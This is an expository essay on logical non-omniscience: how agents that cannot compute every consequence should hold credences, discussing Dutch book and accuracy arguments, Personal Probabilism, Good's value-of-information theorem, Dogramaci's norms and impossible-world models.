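# Logical non-omniscience: how agents that cannot compute all consequences should treat deduced and observed facts

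## Logical omniscience and why computing agents lack it

An agent is logically omniscient if it is certain of every logical truth and believes every logical consequence of its beliefs. Standard probability theory and the standard logics of knowledge both describe agents of this kind. No human is logically omniscient, and no computer can be, so philosophers, logicians and computer scientists have looked for accounts of belief that don't require it.

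Suppose someone has tossed a fair coin and covered it with a hand. A person with nothing more to go on might assign probability one half to the coin being heads, and also to the googolth digit of pi being odd (a googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros). An entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety, treats one half as the intuitive answer about pi. Yet only the answer about the coin is compatible with the axioms of probability. Although the coin has already landed and the digit is already fixed, the digit follows from rules of arithmetic that the person accepts, while nothing they accept determines how the coin landed.

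### What coherence demands

A credence is a degree of belief, given as a number from 0 to 1. A possible world is a complete and consistent way things could be, in which each sentence is either true or false. B is a logical consequence of A (A entails B) when B is true in every possible world where A is true. A logical truth is true in all possible worlds, and tautologies such as "it is raining or it is not raining" are the simplest examples.

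Credences are coherent when they obey the probability axioms. It is as if the agent spread one unit of weight over the possible worlds, and its credence in a sentence were the total weight on the worlds where that sentence is true. No such spread produces incoherent credences. Parikh (2007), in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?*, gives the example of Carol, who has credence 0.3 in X, 0.3 in Y and 0.8 in "X or Y". Someone who bets at Carol's odds, $3 on X, $3 on Y and $2 against "X or Y", comes out at least $2 ahead whatever happens. Parikh points out that nothing stops Carol from having these credences and accepting the bets, so her state of mind is possible even though she is being unwise.

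Two lines now suffice to get omniscience out of coherence:

1. A tautology T is true in every world, so it collects all the weight: cr(T) = 1.
2. If A entails B, the worlds where B is true include all the worlds where A is true, so cr(B) = cr(A) + cr(B and not A) ≥ cr(A).

Suppose the agent is certain of the axioms of arithmetic, A. These axioms entail either that the googolth digit of pi is odd or that it is even. By the second line, the agent's credence in whichever is true must be 1, so it cannot be one half. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2.

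People violate the second line in much easier cases. Parikh cites an experiment from Daniel Kahneman's Nobel lecture in which subjects read about Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student concerned with social justice. Of the respondents, 89% rated "Linda is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "Linda is a bank teller", although the longer sentence entails the shorter one. A moment's thought is enough to correct that mistake, whereas no amount of thinking a person could do would produce the googolth digit of pi.

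Conditionalization, the usual rule for learning, doesn't help either. An agent who follows it and learns E replaces each credence cr(H) with the earlier conditional credence cr(H given E), which is cr(H and E) divided by cr(E). Jeffrey, in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, distinguishes this sense of "Bayesian" from his own, which concerns choosing acts that maximise expected utility. The rule works by taking weight away from worlds where E is false. But pi has the same googolth digit in every possible world, so a coherent agent who calculated the digit would have no weight to move. The same is true of any other calculation, so a coherent agent who learns only by this rule never learns anything by calculating.

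### Forms of omniscience

The literature uses "logical omniscience" for a family of conditions. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, lists seven, of which four matter most:

- Knowledge of tautologies: the agent knows every tautology, however long.
- Closure under known implication: an agent who knows A, and knows that if A then B, also knows B.
- Closure under full entailment: an agent who knows some set of sentences knows everything the set entails.
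- Equal treatment of equivalents: an agent who knows A knows every sentence that is true in exactly the same worlds as A.

Closure under full entailment is the strongest closure condition and implies the others, but real reasoners plainly do not satisfy it. Solaki (2017), in *Steps out of Logical Omniscience*, observes that even the brightest mathematician may know the axioms of set theory without knowing everything that follows from them, and that players who know the state of a game do not always find the winning strategy that follows from it.

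Closure under known implication requires only that an agent who knows both A and "if A then B" also knows B. But if the agent also knows all tautologies, full omniscience follows. Suppose the agent knows P and Q, which together entail R. Then "if P, then if Q then R" is a tautology, so the agent knows it. Since the agent knows P, it also knows "if Q then R", and since it knows Q, it knows R. The same argument works for any finite number of premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* derives omniscience in essentially this way, from two rules that every standard logic of knowledge contains. A theory that avoids full omniscience has to give up at least one of them.

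An agent can fail to treat equivalent sentences alike for a reason unrelated to computing. Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026), in *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*, adapt a case from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. William III of England was not ignorant of whether England could avoid war with France. Adding the tautology "and either it can avoid nuclear war with France or it cannot" to "England can avoid war with France" gives a sentence that is true in exactly the same worlds. But William had no concept of nuclear war, so he could not have considered the longer sentence, however fast he could think. The person asked about pi, by contrast, understands the question but has not done the calculation.

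### Good and Hintikka

The mathematician I. J. Good raised the problem for probability in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950). He considered the proposition that the millionth figure of pi is a 7. Nobody had then calculated that figure, and Good thought it natural, at least for betting, to put the probability at about one tenth. He conceded that his own theory, "in common with most other theories", allows only a probability of 1 or 0.

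Good's repair changed one axiom so that two propositions must have equal probabilities only "if you have seen" that they are equivalent. Beliefs are then judged reasonable or unreasonable at a particular time. When a contradiction turns up in someone's beliefs, we should say that they are now unreasonable, but we need not say that they were unreasonable all along. Good had practical uses in mind. Chess players and applied mathematicians often save time by assuming a theorem because it seems very likely, for example when they take the latest term of a convergent sequence to be close to the limit because the last three terms lie close together.

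The revised axiom permits a credence of one tenth, but it equally permits nine tenths until somebody finishes the calculation. Garrabrant and colleagues raise this objection to every proposal that relaxes the constraint until a proof arrives, since it leaves open how to assign probabilities before then. Good left this harder part of the problem to judgment.

In the logic of knowledge, the problem goes back to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). In Hintikka's analysis, a person knows A when A is true in every possible world compatible with what the person knows. This makes the person logically omniscient, because anything A entails is also true in all those worlds. Hintikka noticed this and granted that a person may know A without seeing that A entails B. He suggested reinterpreting the rules of the logic as describing when a claim is defensible. On this reading,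 if an acceptable argument could lead someone from what they know to B, they cannot defensibly keep saying that they do not know whether B is true.

Jago argues that this does not work. People readily accept that nothing is red all over and green all over at once, yet Hintikka's logic does not count it as something everybody knows. The logic also ascribes knowledge of sentences too long for any physical being to parse, which no argument could bring a person to accept. Defining "indefensible" in terms of the mere existence of a logical proof fixes both mismatches, but then the claim that the logic tracks defensibility means only that it tracks provability. Nobody doubted that, and it gives no reason to think that the logic describes knowledge.

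By 1975 Hintikka had a better diagnosis. He set out four assumptions that cannot all be true:

1. A person knows A exactly when A is true in every world that their knowledge leaves open.
2. Some people know A without knowing something that A entails.
3. A sentence is a logical truth exactly when it is true in every possible world.
4. Every world that a person's knowledge leaves open is logically possible.

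Hintikka kept the claim that people can know something without knowing everything that follows from it, which is hard to deny. He gave up the claim that every world compatible with what a person knows is logically possible. People who cannot work out all the consequences of what they know may have to consider options that only look possible. This idea is the origin of using impossible worlds to model ignorance.

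### Two barriers

How far could a better reasoner go towards omniscience? There are two obstacles, and hardware can do something about only one of them.

The first is undecidability. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936, in effect, that no program can take any sentence of arithmetic and always give a correct verdict on whether it is true. Suppose such a program, D, existed. Sentences of the form "program p eventually stops when run on input i" can be translated into arithmetic, so D could decide those too. We could then write a new program that takes the text of any program p and uses D to decide whether p stops when run on its own text. The new program loops forever if D's verdict is that p stops, and stops otherwise. When run on its own text, the new program does the opposite of D's verdict, so the verdict is wrong. D therefore cannot exist, however much time and memory are available.

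Complexity is the other obstacle. Many questions can be answered by a mechanical method that always works but takes far too long. One can test whether a sentence built from "and", "or" and "not" is a tautology by checking every combination of truth values for its parts. With 100 parts there are 2^100 combinations, and a machine that checked a billion of them each second would need about 40 trillion years. Clever methods are much faster on many such sentences, but a method that is fast on all of them exists only if P equals NP, meaning that everything efficiently verifiable is also efficiently computable. Whether P equals NP was still an open question in June 2026, according to Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026). The googolth digit of pi is also computable in principle but would take too long. A short program would eventually print it, but known methods need a number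 of steps that grows at least in proportion to the digit's position, and a googol is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Parikh objects to explaining a person's ignorance of a single answer by undecidability or complexity, because these are properties of infinite families of questions. For any single question, some trivial program prints the right answer at once. For example, if the question is whether the googolth digit is odd or even, either "print odd" or "print even" is correct.

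The objection is mathematically correct, and it shows that the theorems alone do not explain why an agent is ignorant of one particular fact. But omniscience requires the right answer to every question, which makes it a claim about an infinite family, so the theorems apply to it directly. An agent that has both trivial programs for a single digit still has to find out which one is correct, and it can do so only with general methods for computing digits, which are slow.

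Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate the idealisation with two imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game from outside and can hold in his head every game he might be playing. He may not know which game it is, but he knows what each one does with any given input. Emmy is part of the world she reasons about, so she is smaller than it and cannot store even one fully detailed hypothesis about it. The most developed theory of agents like Alexei is Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which weighs all computable environments and is itself uncomputable.

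### Evidence and hypotheses

The problem affects ordinary learning from experience as well as mathematics. By Bayes' theorem, an agent's credence in a hypothesis after seeing some evidence depends on the likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis. Often the agent can find a likelihood only by working out what the hypothesis implies.

A sealed box flashes red or green. On one hypothesis, it chooses the colour by tossing a fair coin. On the rival pi hypothesis, it flashes red if the googolth digit of pi is odd and green if it is even. An agent gives each hypothesis a credence of one half, then sees the box flash red. If the digit is odd, red had probability 1 on the pi hypothesis, and the agent's credence in that hypothesis should rise to two thirds. If the digit is even, red had probability 0, and the credence should fall to zero. An agent who does not know the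 digit would like to use a likelihood of one half and keep its credence at one half. Coherence forbids this response, even though it seems sensible. The case is artificial, but a physicist who has a theory and has not yet solved its equations is in much the same position.

### Explosion

The principle of explosion, by which everything follows from a contradiction, makes it hard to describe an agent who is wrong about logic rather than merely unsure. To prove the principle, suppose both A and not-A. A implies "A or B" for any B. But not-A rules out A, so B follows.

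Together with closure under full entailment, this commits an agent with one inconsistency to believing everything. Parikh notes that someone may believe that all men are equal, that Gandhi and Hitler were men, and that Gandhi and Hitler were not equal, without being at all inclined to agree that pigs fly. Their incomplete reasoning keeps them from believing everything. A possible-worlds model cannot represent such a person, because no possible world makes all three beliefs true. The probability axioms don't solve the problem either, because a contradiction has credence 0, so a credence conditional on it would be 0 divided by 0.

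Explosion is also a problem for agents who are merely uncertain. The Alignment Forum entry describes someone deciding what to pay for a bet on the googolth digit, with a credence of one half that it is even and one half that it is odd. One of these parities is impossible, and anything follows from an impossibility, including that the bettor wins $1 billion. The bet therefore seems worth at least $500 million. By the same reasoning, the bettor also loses $1 billion, or any other sum. An agent who keeps a credence of one half in each parity therefore cannot use all of classical logic to reason from each one. The agent needs some rule that blocks the inference from the wrong parity to winning $1 billion, and the probability axioms don't provide one.

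## Whether rationality requires certainty of every logical truth

No computing agent can be logically omniscient, but omniscience might still be the right standard to judge one by. Nobody plays perfect chess, but we still count a grandmaster's blunder as a mistake. Someone who has a credence of one half that the googolth digit of pi is odd may be making the same kind of mistake, excusable but real. Philosophers have offered three main arguments for this view.

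### Bets, accuracy and simple steps

A Dutch book is a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used the idea in the 1920s and 1930s to argue that credences should be coherent:

1. An agent with credence p in X should pay any price below p × $S for a bet that returns $S if X is true and nothing if X is false. Someone who is 70% confident of rain should pay $6.49, for example, for a bet that returns $10 if it rains.
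2. If an agent's credences are incoherent, there are bets that the agent should accept one by one, according to premise 1, but that together lose money in every possible world.
3. Credences are irrational if they call for choices that leave the agent worse off in every possible world than refusing the bets would.
4. So incoherent credences are irrational.

De Finetti proved the second premise as a theorem. Carol's loss of at least $2 on her credences of 0.3 in X, 0.3 in Y and 0.8 in "X or Y" is an example. The argument also applies to the digits of pi, because a coherent agent is certain of every logical truth. Suppose the googolth digit is odd, and therefore odd in every possible world. Someone with credence one half that it is even should pay $4.90 for a bet that returns $10 if it is even. They lose $4.90 in every possible world, so this single bet is a Dutch book. If the digit is even,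 the corresponding bet on odd is a Dutch book.

The accuracy argument, which the philosopher James Joyce published in 1998, scores credences by their distance from the truth and doesn't involve money. One common score, the Brier score, adds up the squared differences between the agent's credence in each sentence and that sentence's truth value (1 if true, 0 if false), so lower scores are better.

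1. On any legitimate score, each credence expects itself to do better than any other. The Brier score passes this test. An agent with credence 0.7 in rain expects a credence of x to score 0.7(1 − x)² + 0.3x², which is lowest when x is 0.7.
2. If an agent's credences are incoherent, some other credences in the same sentences have a better score in every possible world.
3. Credences are irrational if some particular alternative is more accurate in every possible world.
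4. So incoherent credences are irrational.

Suppose someone has credence 0.6 that it will rain and 0.6 that it will not. Their score is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whether or not it rains. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would score 0.50 either way, so they are more accurate in every possible world. The difference is larger for the digit of pi. If the digit is odd, credences of 1 in "odd" and 0 in "even" have a perfect score of 0 in every possible world, while credences of one half in each score 0.5.

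The remaining argument needs neither bets nor scores. Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, sets it out in order to reject it:

1. A rational person must accept whatever follows by one simple step from what they already accept, such as the step from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q".
2. In first-order logic (the logic of "and", "or", "not", "all" and "some"), a finite chain of simple steps leads from any premises to each of their consequences.
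3. So a person who never failed to take a required step would accept every consequence of what they accept.

The first premise sounds modest, and David Christensen, a philosopher who defends logical omniscience as an ideal, has a good example to support it. Kelly notices a grizzly cub nearby and knows that being near one is dangerous, but she doesn't conclude that she is in danger. Cherry also knows that being near a cub is dangerous, but she doesn't conclude that Kelly is in danger, because she doesn't know that Kelly is near one. Only Kelly has reasoned badly. Christensen thinks that a person who made no mistakes like Kelly's would be logically omniscient.

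### Which worlds count as "every world"

A bookmaker can be sure of profiting from the bet on pi only by knowing the digit. But a bookmaker who had peeked at a covered coin could be just as sure of beating someone with credence one half in heads, and nobody thinks that person is irrational. The accuracy argument has a similar weakness. As Dogramaci points out, an accurate attitude isn't necessarily rational, even if its accuracy is provable. Someone who was certain of Fermat's Last Theorem without ever having come across a proof would have had a perfectly accurate credence, but not a rational one.

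In *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967), the philosopher Ian Hacking starts with a person who has to bet money on a remote digit of pi. To comply fully with the standard theory, that person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Hacking replies to the Dutch book argument by asking which worlds its third premise is about.

Richard Pettigrew, who developed this reply in 2021, considers several answers to the question of which worlds are relevant. If only the actual world counted, anyone who chose a losing bet would be irrational, which confuses the rational choice with the choice that turns out best. If the relevant worlds were all those that are possible given the real identities of things, people could be judged irrational merely for lacking information. For example, the civil rights leader Stokely Carmichael later took the name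 Kwame Ture, so there is no such world in which Carmichael was a protégé of the organiser Ella Baker and Ture was not. Someone who had never heard of the name change might bet that Carmichael was her protégé and Ture was not. The bet would lose in every relevant world, even though the bettor had not reasoned badly.

Pettigrew takes rationality to mean doing as well as one can from one's own limited perspective. On his view, a choice is irrational when some alternative is better in every world that the agent's experience and reasoning have not yet ruled out, because the agent is then in a position to see the problem. Hacking called such worlds personally possible. Each is a complete assignment of truth values, and it may be logically impossible. Seeing a goat rules out the worlds in which there is no goat there, and working through the truth table of a tautology rules out the worlds in which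 it is false. The argument doesn't depend on what logically impossible worlds are made of, as long as each one gives a truth value to every sentence in which the agent has a credence.

For any set of worlds, the mathematics behind the Dutch book and accuracy arguments shows that an agent's credences avoid both a sure loss and a uniformly more accurate rival exactly when they are a weighted average of the truth values in those worlds. Applying this result to the logically possible worlds gives the ordinary probability axioms, which require logical omniscience. If we instead use the worlds that are personally possible for the agent, we get the norm that Pettigrew calls Personal Probabilism, which says that the agent's credences should be a weighted average of the truth values in those worlds.

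For someone who has not calculated the googolth digit of pi, the digit is odd in some personally possible worlds and even in others. If they give each group of worlds half the weight, their credence in each parity is one half. A bet on the wrong parity still wins in some of these worlds, so the agent no longer faces a loss in every world they consider possible.

### Three sentences and eight worlds

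Pettigrew illustrates the norm with an agent who has credences in just three sentences, A, B and C. C is the sentence "A or B", but the agent has not looked at its structure and so has not noticed this. At first, all eight ways of assigning truth values to the three sentences are personally possible.

| World | A | B | C | Once the agent sees that C is "A or B" | Once the agent also learns that A and B exclude each other |
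|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | true | open | out |
| 2 | true | true | false | out | out |
| 3 | true | false | true | open | open |
| 4 | true | false | false | out | out |
| 5 | false | true | true | open | open |
| 6 | false | true | false | out | out |
| 7 | false | false | true | out | out |
| 8 | false | false | false | open | open |

At first the norm requires only that each credence be between 0 and 1, because any three such credences match some weighting of the eight worlds. The agent may have credence 0.9 in A and 0.1 in C, even though A entails C.

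Then the agent sees that C is "A or B". This rules out worlds 2, 4, 6 and 7. The remaining worlds have weights w₁, w₃, w₅ and w₈, so cr(A) = w₁ + w₃, cr(B) = w₁ + w₅ and cr(C) = w₁ + w₃ + w₅. So cr(C) must be at least as high as both cr(A) and cr(B). It also can't exceed cr(A) + cr(B), which equals cr(C) + w₁.

Finally, the agent learns that A and B cannot both be true. That rules out world 1, so w₁ becomes zero and cr(C) = cr(A) + cr(B). This is the ordinary addition rule for probabilities, and the agent must follow it because it has now done the reasoning behind it.

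Carol's credences of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.8 are rational when all eight worlds are open. They become irrational as soon as she sees that the third sentence is the disjunction of the other two, since 0.8 is more than 0.3 + 0.3. This seems right, because we would not blame her for those credences if the sentences were too long and tangled for her to see the connection.

Carol cannot simply conditionalize on what she learned when she saw the connection, because it was not one of her three sentences. The norm as stated specifies only which credences are acceptable at a given time, so it gives no rule for getting from her old credences to new ones.

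### Whether the weaker norm forbids anything

Dogramaci worries that norms of this type are empty. His direct target is Robbie Williams's norm, a close relative of Personal Probabilism on which the relevant worlds are those that might be actual from the person's own point of view. A student might follow a correct proof and be certain of every premise, but not of the conclusion. The student can say, "For me, the conclusion might still be false." If that is enough to make a world where the conclusion is false possible for the student, the student's uncertainty doesn't violate the norm.

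The same move works for the addition rule. Someone might have a credence of one half in rain, one half in snow, and three quarters in "rain or snow". These credences look incoherent if we assume that it can't both rain and snow, but we could always say that the person thinks it might do both. Dogramaci holds that we should never call someone irrational when we could just credit them with one more possibility, which would mean that nobody ever breaks the norm.

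Pettigrew replies that the charge rests on a logical error. Even if there is no sentence that everyone must be certain of, some people may still have to be certain of some sentences. Pettigrew, for example, has taught logic many times and has checked by truth table that "if p then q" entails "if not q then not p". This rules out, for Pettigrew, every world in which the entailment fails, so the norm requires certainty. Someone can still violate this requirement, because ruling out worlds and setting credences are separate mental processes, and the second may misfire and leave a credence at 0.5 when it should be 1.

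This deals with the charge as a matter of logic, but I think we should be more cautious about the point concerning attribution.

 

When a student follows a proof and stays unsure, we need a way to tell whether the student has ruled out the worlds in which the conclusion is false. If the student's own say-so settled this, Dogramaci would be right. Pettigrew mostly leaves the matter open but sketches one option, on which a person rules out a world when a reliable process of thought or perception delivers a set of worlds that does not include it. On that account, the student has ruled those worlds out, whatever the student says, and the norm has real content.

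Personal Probabilism also faces a difficulty in the opposite direction. Pettigrew says that a sentence cannot become true in all of a person's open worlds without the person realising it. But someone starting a sudoku already understands the rules, which excludes every world in which a row, column or box repeats a digit. They have also read the printed clues, which excludes every world in which a clue is wrong. Only one way of filling in the grid is left, so Personal Probabilism seems to demand certainty of the solution before the solver has filled in a single cell. Pettigrew's own examples combine information automatically in this way. Learning that South Africa won the 2019 Rugby World Cup excludes the worlds in which England won it, provided one has already learned that they are different teams and that only one team can win.

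Pettigrew could answer that the solver can understand a rule without excluding every world that breaks it, and excludes those worlds only by noticing, cell by cell, that they break it. That would again account for the solver's ignorance. But the explanation would then depend mostly on an account of noticing, which Personal Probabilism does not include.

### Laziness and the price of calculating

Personal Probabilism alone gives no grounds for criticizing a person who never reasons. Such a person rules nothing out by reasoning, and so has to be certain of very little. If the standard is omniscience, however, this person falls far short of it.

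Hacking saw that a theorem of I. J. Good's, also from 1967, supplies the missing complaint. Suppose an agent will choose the option with the highest expected utility, but can first get the answer to some question for free and conditionalize on it. Good proved that, by the agent's present credences, getting the answer first is never worse in expectation than choosing straight away, and is strictly better if some answer the agent thinks possible would change the choice.

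To prove this, let *a* be the option that looks best now. Given any particular answer, the agent will take the option that is then best, which must be at least as good as *a*. Averaging over the possible answers, weighted by the agent's credence in each, the informed choice is therefore at least as good as *a*. Leonard Savage also had this result, and Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended it to agents who are not certain of the information they receive.

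Suppose a bookmaker offers an agent a bet on a particular digit of pi. The agent can decline, or accept and win $10 if the digit is odd and lose $10 if it is even. If the agent has a credence of one half in each parity, accepting without checking has an expected value of ½ × $10 − ½ × $10 = $0. If the agent can calculate the digit first, they will accept when it is odd and decline when it is even, which has an expected value of ½ × $10 + ½ × $0 = $5.

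The theorem limits how much an agent should spend on calculating the digit. If finding it costs less than $5 in time and trouble, the agent ought to find it, and we can criticise an agent who doesn't. If it costs more, the agent ought not to try. A laptop can compute the thousandth digit with almost no time or trouble, but no prize would justify trying to compute the googolth.

On this approach, what counts as lazy depends on the person. A logic teacher who is unsure of a basic law has no excuse, because she could settle it in seconds. A student who first saw truth tables yesterday might need half an hour, and may reasonably have more important things to do. This seems to me an advantage over any attempt to draw one line between obvious and obscure logical truths.

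The theorem also has a version for accuracy. An agent with credence one half that the digit is odd expects a Brier score of 0.25 on that sentence, and expects a score of 0 after calculating. So calculating has some value even when no bet is on offer, although someone has to decide how much money a gain in accuracy is worth.

Good's theorem has limits. In the bet on the digit, an agent with credence 0.9 in "odd" values the unchecked bet at $8 and the checked bet at $9, so calculating is worth only $1. At credence 1 it is worth nothing. A person who has become certain of something false about arithmetic therefore has no reason, from their own point of view, to check it, and Good's theorem gives no grounds for criticizing them. Working out whether a calculation is worth the effort also takes calculation, so an agent for whom reasoning takes effort can't always apply the theorem effortlessly.

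### An ideal for logic but not for facts

Smithies (2015), in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*, takes the opposite side and defends what he calls the Asymmetry Thesis: rationality requires omniscience and infallibility about logic, but not about empirical matters. Many philosophers find this arbitrary. Richard Foley objected in 1993 that if every departure from logical omniscience is a departure from ideal rationality, every departure from empirical omniscience should be one too. Daniel Garber, whom *In Defense of Right Reason* quotes, called the asymmetry "on the face of it, absurd". One of Garber's examples is the least prime number greater than one million. (It is 1,000,003, and most rational people have never given it a thought.)

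Smithies answers with a thought experiment. Descartes imagined a demon who feeds somebody false experiences. The victim is wrong about nearly everything in their surroundings, but may be perfectly rational, since they are responding sensibly to how things seem. A different demon might make it seem that contradictions are true, or that a conjunction can be false when both its parts are true. If the victim believes these things, the demon has damaged their rationality.

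Smithies holds that logical facts themselves justify beliefs about logic. Unlike experience, which justifies beliefs about the world, these facts cannot mislead, so on this view everybody already has justification to be certain of every logical truth. People usually lack the ability to use that justification. Someone who correctly guesses a complicated theorem has justification to believe it, but their belief is not justified, because the same habit of guessing could easily have led them to a falsehood. Proving the theorem puts them in a much better position.

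An obvious objection is that no human could be certain of every logical truth. Smithies denies that this matters. People with Capgras delusion believe that an impostor has replaced their spouse. They can't help believing this, but the belief is still irrational. If some people can be subject to standards they cannot meet, perhaps everyone can be.

Smithies also allows a looser, ordinary standard that takes human limits into account. Suppose someone is given 50 theorems and 50 negations of theorems, all too complicated for them to tell apart better than chance. By this standard, the person should have a credence of one half in each. Higher credences in the real theorems would be closer to the ideal numbers, but only by luck, and getting nearer to the ideal requires better reasoning. So Smithies and Hacking would give the same practical advice about the googolth digit. They disagree about whether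 a person who follows it still falls short of something rationality demands.

The demon case does not settle whether rationality requires certainty of every logical truth, because its victims are confused about contradictions and conjunctions, which anyone who can reason at all has to handle correctly. If a demon hid the googolth digit of pi from us, we would be exactly as we are now. We already don't know that digit, and few people feel that this makes us less rational.

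Pettigrew accepts a version of the same asymmetry for a different reason. If an agent can reason without using any resources, then Good's theorem, especially its accuracy version, implies that it should learn every logical truth, because each one makes its credences more accurate in expectation. Observation may still use resources, because the agent has to go and look, so it need not know every empirical fact.

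Smithies holds that the ideal applies to everyone and that we all fall short of it, whereas Pettigrew holds that it applies only to agents for whom reasoning takes no time or effort. On Pettigrew's view, a person who sensibly declines to calculate a digit does not fall short. By the same argument, rationality would require empirical omniscience if observation also took no time or effort, so Pettigrew's asymmetry between logical and empirical facts does not depend on the special nature of logic. No computer, however fast, could be the agent Pettigrew describes, because no program can decide every sentence of arithmetic.

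The demand for certainty about every logical truth is open to dispute, even for an ideal agent. In *Higher-Order Evidence and the Normativity of Logic*, Mattias Skipper argues that it can conflict with the demand to respect one's evidence. An agent might get strong evidence that its logical beliefs are irrational. Skipper thinks refusing to revise them would then be dogmatic, even if the agent's reasoning were infallible.

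### Requirements that depend on interest and knowledge

Dogramaci thinks the word "ideal" has caused a lot of confusion here because it has two senses. In one sense, a theory idealises by leaving out limits on memory, time and speed, as a physics problem ignores friction. This makes the theory easier to work with, but it is no reason to believe what the theory implies about rationality. In the other sense, an ideally rational person never breaks a norm of rationality. Defenders of omniscience need this second sense, but they then have to find a norm that tells people to carry out every possible calculation, and it is hard to see why there would be one. Advice to calculate faster is good for becoming a fast calculator, but that doesn't make it a norm of rationality. Similarly, nobody ought to count every jellybean in every jar, even though someone who did would be an extraordinary counter.

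Dogramaci explains the case of Kelly and the bear using an idea from Gilbert Harman, a philosopher who argued in 1986 that people should avoid cluttering their minds. From "birds fly" a person may infer "birds fly or the moon is made of cheese", but they have no reason to draw this inference or endless others like it. But if they are interested in a question, or ought to be, they must believe the answer when it follows by a simple step from what they know, or when they recognise that it follows. Kelly is at fault because she ought to be interested in whether she is in danger, and she could work it out in one simple step.

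This undermines the first premise of the argument from simple steps, because simple steps are usually optional. A long proof has many intermediate lines that interest nobody until they see where the proof is going, and a person curious about the final theorem can't reach it in one simple step. Someone who does take an interest in each line as it comes must accept it then, but at no point must they already have accepted them all.

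The same distinction provides a reply to Smithies, who assumes that rationality requires people to believe whatever they have sufficient justification to believe. Dogramaci sees no reason to grant this even outside logic. Anyone looking at a busy street has sufficient justification for hundreds of beliefs about the colours of coats and the positions of bicycles, and can be rational without forming them. Perhaps we do have justification for every logical truth, but that would make believing them all permissible, not obligatory. Christensen compares ideal rationality with ideal chess, which is beyond any human player. But thinkers can often avoid forming an opinion, an option chess players lack because they have to move on every turn.

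In place of the probability axioms, Dogramaci proposes norms that adapt Hacking's and apply to sentences that a person has considered, or ought to have considered:

- If the person can know that a sentence is true, their credence in it should be 1.
- If they can know that one sentence is not true without another's being true, their credence in the second should be at least as high as in the first.
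- If they can know that exactly one of several sentences is true, their credences in those sentences should add up to 1.

"Can know" means being in a position to know, as Kelly is in a position to know that she is in danger. If the norms applied only to what people actually know, anyone could escape them by refusing to believe things. But nobody is in a position to know a remote theorem without a proof.

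These norms give sensible results in the cases so far. A person who considers the googolth digit can know that it is either odd or even and not both, but not which. Their credences in the two should therefore add up to 1, and one half in each is fine. The people who rated "Linda is a feminist bank teller" as more probable than "Linda is a bank teller" were at fault, because they could easily have known that the first can't be true without the second. They can't excuse themselves by insisting that for them it might be otherwise, because what a person is in a position to know isn't up to that person.

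Dogramaci adds that rationality requires more than following these rules about credences at a single time, because someone could satisfy them through a bizarre train of thought that nobody would call rational. So there must also be norms of reasoning, which tell people to revise their credences on the basis of what they can know. For example, a detective who knows that exactly one of the butler and the maid did it should adjust her credences in each one's guilt until they add up to 1, and should do so because of that knowledge. Dogramaci thinks the norms of reasoning are more basic and explain the rules about credences at a single time.

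The proposal has drawbacks. There is no agreed analysis of being in a position to know something, and Dogramaci defines "simple consequence" only by example. The first norm also demands certainty about ordinary facts. If I am in a position to know that I have hands, I should be as certain of it as of any tautology, which Dogramaci accepts. But the proposal explains why Kelly is at fault and the person who can't name the googolth digit is not, without requiring us to say that both have failed and only one has an excuse.

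Neither Dogramaci's norms nor Personal Probabilism does much to constrain credences short of certainty. Someone who has calculated nothing can give "odd" a credence of 0.99 and "even" 0.01 and still satisfy both. A credence of one half in each looks far more reasonable, but explaining why requires a further principle.

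## Modelling ignorance of logic with impossible worlds

Hintikka was not alone in letting a person's open possibilities include worlds that only look possible. Max Cresswell had used such worlds in the early 1970s, and in 1982 Veikko Rantala set out the formal model that many later writers build on. (Philosophers also use impossible worlds to decide when "if" sentences with impossible antecedents are true, which is a separate job.)

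Here, a world is a list of the sentences that are true in it. In a possible world, the simple sentences on the list determine which compound sentences are on it, so "A and B" appears exactly when A and B both appear. An impossible world need not follow this rule. Its list may contain "A and B" without A, both A and not-A, or neither A nor not-A.

An agent believes a sentence when it is true in all the agent's open worlds, possible and impossible. In *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, Skipper and Bjerring extend this to credences by defining the agent's credence in a sentence as the total weight on the open worlds where it is true. Suppose the googolth digit of pi is odd. An agent can put half the weight on possible worlds where the digit is odd and half on impossible worlds where it is even, with the axioms of arithmetic true in all of them. The agent is then certain of the axioms but has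 a credence of one half in each parity, which violates coherence.

The model also helps with the case of the bettor who seemed forced to conclude that the wrong parity would win them $1 billion. In a world where the digit has the wrong parity, the bettor need not win anything, because no rule puts the sentence saying that they win on that world's list.

### When any list counts as a world

Daniel Nolan proposed in 1997 that every incomplete or inconsistent set of sentences should count as an impossible world. This removes logical omniscience completely, but it also removes everything else we would call reasoning. For any two sentences, some world makes the first true and not the second, so an agent may believe that it is cold and raining without believing that it is raining. Credences can likewise be any numbers from 0 to 1, as with Pettigrew's agent who had not yet noticed how three sentences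 were related. The weights on the worlds still add up to 1, but an agent may have credence 0.9 in "A and B" and 0.1 in A.

Real people draw at least some simple inferences from their beliefs. In an example from Skipper and Bjerring, an employee is thinking of asking for a pay rise. The employee believes that the boss is generous only on days when she has cycled to work, and that her bike isn't in the rack, so the employee decides to wait. To explain the decision, we have to suppose that the employee put these two beliefs together, and a model in which beliefs have no logical connections gives us no reason to expect that.

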